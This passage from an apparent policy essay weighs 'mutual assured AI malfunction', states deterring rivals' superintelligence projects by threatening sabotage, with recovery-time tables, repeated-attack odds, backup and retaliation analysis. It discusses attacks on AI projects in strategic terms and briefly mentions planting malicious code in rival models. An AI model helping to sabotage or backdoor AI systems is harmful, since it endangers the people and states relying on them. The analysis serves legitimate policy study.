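Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, argued in March 2025 that a state might have no reason to give in. In the reasoning Hendrycks and Khoja quote, halting a programme is essentially as bad for the state as being attacked, because it loses the programme either way, and if it races, the attack might fail. This objection is stronger when the attack destroys only weights, because the project in the earlier example for case B recovers in about 120 days, whereas a project that keeps a promise to stop does not resume.

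MIRI tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The state can't take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The rival can tell when the state crosses it.
3. The rival can explain clearly where it is.
4. The state believes that the rival is able to carry out its threat.
5. The state believes that the rival is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the possible gain.
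7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

Recovery time mainly affects whether the rival can really stop the project and whether the loss outweighs the gain. MIRI doubts both. It expects sabotage only to delay a project, since developers can restart training or go back to a checkpoint from before the damage. In case B they have no checkpoint, but they can still restart. MIRI argues that a mere delay on the way to possible world dominance would not deter a highly motivated state.

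MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved. Players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. The essay reports that even physical attacks had not yet halted development in any observed game. It acknowledges that the sample is small, and players may be more willing than real leaders to keep going after an attack.

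Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and each side can be almost certain that its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. AI progress has no such obvious threshold, and rivals may not see it happening. Sabotage might fail, and even if it works, the victim can rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. They also doubt that the leader would pull far enough ahead for rivals to panic. In April 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal a leading model.

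In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment and expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years passing before some of its discoveries become useful. If so, a state that lost four months would fall only a little behind in several fields, so the loss would be a weak reason either to attack or to hold back.

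An attack might also make the victim try harder, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid. Or the victim might pool its surviving chips, which nearly cancelled the delay in some of the simulated attacks. Suppose a project loses two months of its lead in an attack, but the government then gives it enough extra chips to speed up its research by 30%. The project would make up the loss in about seven months, and after that it would be further ahead than if it had not been attacked.

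This argument requires the attack to cause the extra effort. A government that already believed it was racing for world dominance would probably have pooled its chips anyway, so an attack would change its plans less. The argument is strongest for a government that had left AI to private companies and did not regard it as a race.

If a state hardened its project against sabotage after losing its weights, a later crisis could be more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain.

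### Why months may be enough

The simplest reply is that American rivals are only about three months behind, so the leader could easily lose first place if its research halted for four months.

A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defends MAIM argues that the threat to a state is the gap in capability, and that a delay of even a few months can open a large gap when progress accelerates. Suppose the last stage, in which AI does all the research, takes six months, and a project loses its models just before starting it. If the project takes four months to recover, a rival that had been level with it would by then be two thirds of the way through that stage.

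That example only works if a rival is close behind and free to keep developing its own AI. MAIM is supposed to stop the rival too, and if it does, the delay harms the project much less.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. A state could tie its threats to fully automated AI research, which they consider an especially risky route, and so push its rival towards safer methods. Milder sabotage would show that the state was serious and might do worse. If the rival responded by hardening its project and refusing to talk, other states would learn a good deal about its intentions.

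They also point out that hardening takes resources away from research, and could set a project back more than an attack would. Suppose heavy security slows a project's research by 10%. The project then loses 1.2 months of progress a year, whether or not anyone attacks. In the earlier calculation, a loss that took four months to repair shortened a project's lead by about 1.6 months. If an attack has a 50% chance of causing such a loss, the expected loss is 0.8 months, so a project expecting one attack a year would do better without the extra security.

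This argument applies better to data centres than to weights. Moving thousands of chips underground is slow and expensive, but an extra copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 fits on one hard drive. A few well-guarded copies would cheaply remove most of the danger. But they would also give spies more places to steal the model from, and the commenter counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage.

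A delay could also give governments time to negotiate. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, a pause might help both governments recognize this. But four months is a short time for two distrustful states to agree on inspections, and the victim of an attack may be unwilling to negotiate. A threat not yet carried out leaves more time and goodwill for negotiation, provided the other side believes it.

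Leaders may also be more risk-averse than the formula above assumes. MIRI grants that a government might refuse to invest heavily in a project that will probably fail, even when the possible prize makes the investment worthwhile on average. This argument applies more strongly to losing a data centre than to losing weights, because losing the weights destroys much less of the investment.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to put numbers on the whole argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the state making threats:

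| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 25%. These probabilities are one researcher's judgements. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. Destroying only the weights would not reach the six-month threshold in the 120-day example, so an attacker would need to do more damage, find a victim that recovered more slowly or attack again.

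### Attacking again and again

If attacks come every R months, each one succeeds, and the project needs D months to recover, then it has its best model for a share

(R − D) / R

of the time. If D is at least as long as R, it never has the model, because each attack comes before it has recovered from the last.

| Months between attacks | 2 months to recover | 4 months to recover | 8 months to recover |
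|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 12 | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 24 | 92% | 83% | 67% |

A short recovery time is less reassuring if the attacker can strike often. A project that takes four months to recover is without its best model two thirds of the time if an attacker destroys the weights every six months.

The zeros in the table hold only if every attack succeeds. If attacks came every three months and half failed, a project that took four months to recover would still have its model about 42% of the time.

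Repeated attacks also reduce a lead. If each attack delays the project by 1.6 months and attacks come every six months, the fifth, two years after the first, would use up a seven-month lead. But keeping a project without its best model for three years would take nine successful attacks, one every four months, and its staff would keep improving their methods during that time. The "some years" that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for would be very hard to achieve by destroying weights alone.

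It would also be hard for an attacker to keep succeeding. The victim would look for the weakness the attacker had used and fix it, and would store more copies of its models in more places. It would probably also become more secretive, which matters because MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal admits. A government might also believe that one loss was an accident, but it would be unlikely to believe that about three in a row.

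Suppose the first attack has a 60% chance of success and each later one has half the chance of the one before. Then even an endless series of attacks would succeed only 1.2 times on average and shorten the project's lead by about two months. An attacker could hold several methods in reserve to improve these odds, but it would have to prepare them all in advance without knowing which would still work.

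### What the threatened state wants

The same delay can be a disaster or a nuisance, depending on why the state wants advanced AI.

| Aim | Effect of losing four months | Is the threat likely to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| To be first | Fatal if a rival is less than four months behind | Yes, if rivals are close and the attack is likely to work |
| Not to be last | Leaves the state further behind, or behind for the first time | Only if rivals hold back too |
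| To have the capability at all | Postpones it | Hardly |

The expected delay from a possible attack is a poor guide to whether the threat will deter a state that wants to be first. Suppose one such state has a three-month lead and another has a seven-month lead, and each faces a 50% chance of an attack that would stop its research for four months. The expected delay is two months for both. But the first state has a 50% chance of losing its lead, while the second would still be three months ahead even if attacked.

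A state that mainly fears domination by a rival may prefer to race and risk an attack, because it would certainly fall behind if it stopped while its rival continued. It can safely stop only if the rival stops too. MAIM's supporters could reply that their threat applies to everyone, and *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that mutual deterrence slows both sides. Mutual deterrence requires each state to be able to see and sabotage the other's project, and Barnett and Scher think the arrangement is stable only while states can do both.

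A state that just wants the capability, perhaps for its economy or its own defence, has little reason to abandon its project over a possible four-month delay. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow the United States closely, let the Americans build AGI first and then make better use of it. Such a state would fear losing access to American research more than losing a model that it could soon replace. It might also not want to sabotage American projects, since it hopes to learn from them.

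The leader could also be the attacker. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, found that war over AGI was unlikely, but that a preventive attack was more likely to be made to protect a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If a follower was two months from matching the leader, a four-month delay would put it six months away. If the leader was improving quickly, that delay could keep the follower from ever catching up. The follower might have a strong reason to avoid such an attack, but giving up its project would leave the monopoly in place.

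### Whether every copy is gone

An attacker can't count on a delay of months unless it has destroyed every copy of the weights. If it has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of destroying all of them when there are ten and only a 4% chance when there are thirty. In practice the chances are not independent, because several copies may sit on the same network, but one offline copy that the attacker doesn't know about is enough to prevent a delay of months.

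The victim has no reason to admit that a copy survived. An attacker that believed it had delayed the project by four months might cancel other plans, then find that the delay was only four days. It could also wrongly suspect that a copy survived and attack again.

Deterrence depends on what the threatened state believes, and that state knows much more about its own copies than the attacker does. A government confident in its hidden backups will have little fear of losing its weights. It could announce that it has these backups without revealing where they are. An attacker that believed this would have little reason to target the weights, but might attack the data centres instead, where it could at least check the damage.

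Doubt can also help an attacker. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its models militarily, even with every copy intact. Removing the doubt could require training again from data and code that the government trusted, which might take about as long as recovering from case B.

### The risk of retaliation

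Sabotage can start a war that harms the attacker far more than the sabotage helped it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because a state may hold back if it expects sabotage from anyone. That is true of the threatened state, but the attacker still has to consider what happens if the victim finds out. Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, though attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. The loss of every model would be hard to overlook, and the victim would have strong reasons to investigate.

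The risk an attacker should accept depends on the length of the delay. An attacker that would accept a 3% chance of war to gain two years should accept only a 0.25% chance to gain two months, if it values delay in proportion to its length. A threat to destroy weights is therefore less believable than a threat to do longer-lasting damage, unless those two months would decide the race. A desperate state might accept much worse odds. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen in chess, since a state that is losing the race may not mind if the other side destroys its weaker models in return.

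Whether months of delay would deter a state also depends on how much it would gain by reaching AGI first. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If governments came to agree, they would have less fear of being second and less reason to risk racing or sabotage. But Mueller warns that even a false fear of defeat could be enough to start an attack.

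Misjudgement is also the main worry in the RAND criticism that Mazarr quotes, according to which MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would be watching for a moment of danger that nobody knows how to recognise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and invest in resilience so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. For weights, resilience could be as simple as keeping sealed backups and practising restoring them. Unlike a threat of retaliation, these backups would give a rival no new reason to feel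 threatened, but they would remove one of the milder ways to stop a project that really was dangerous.
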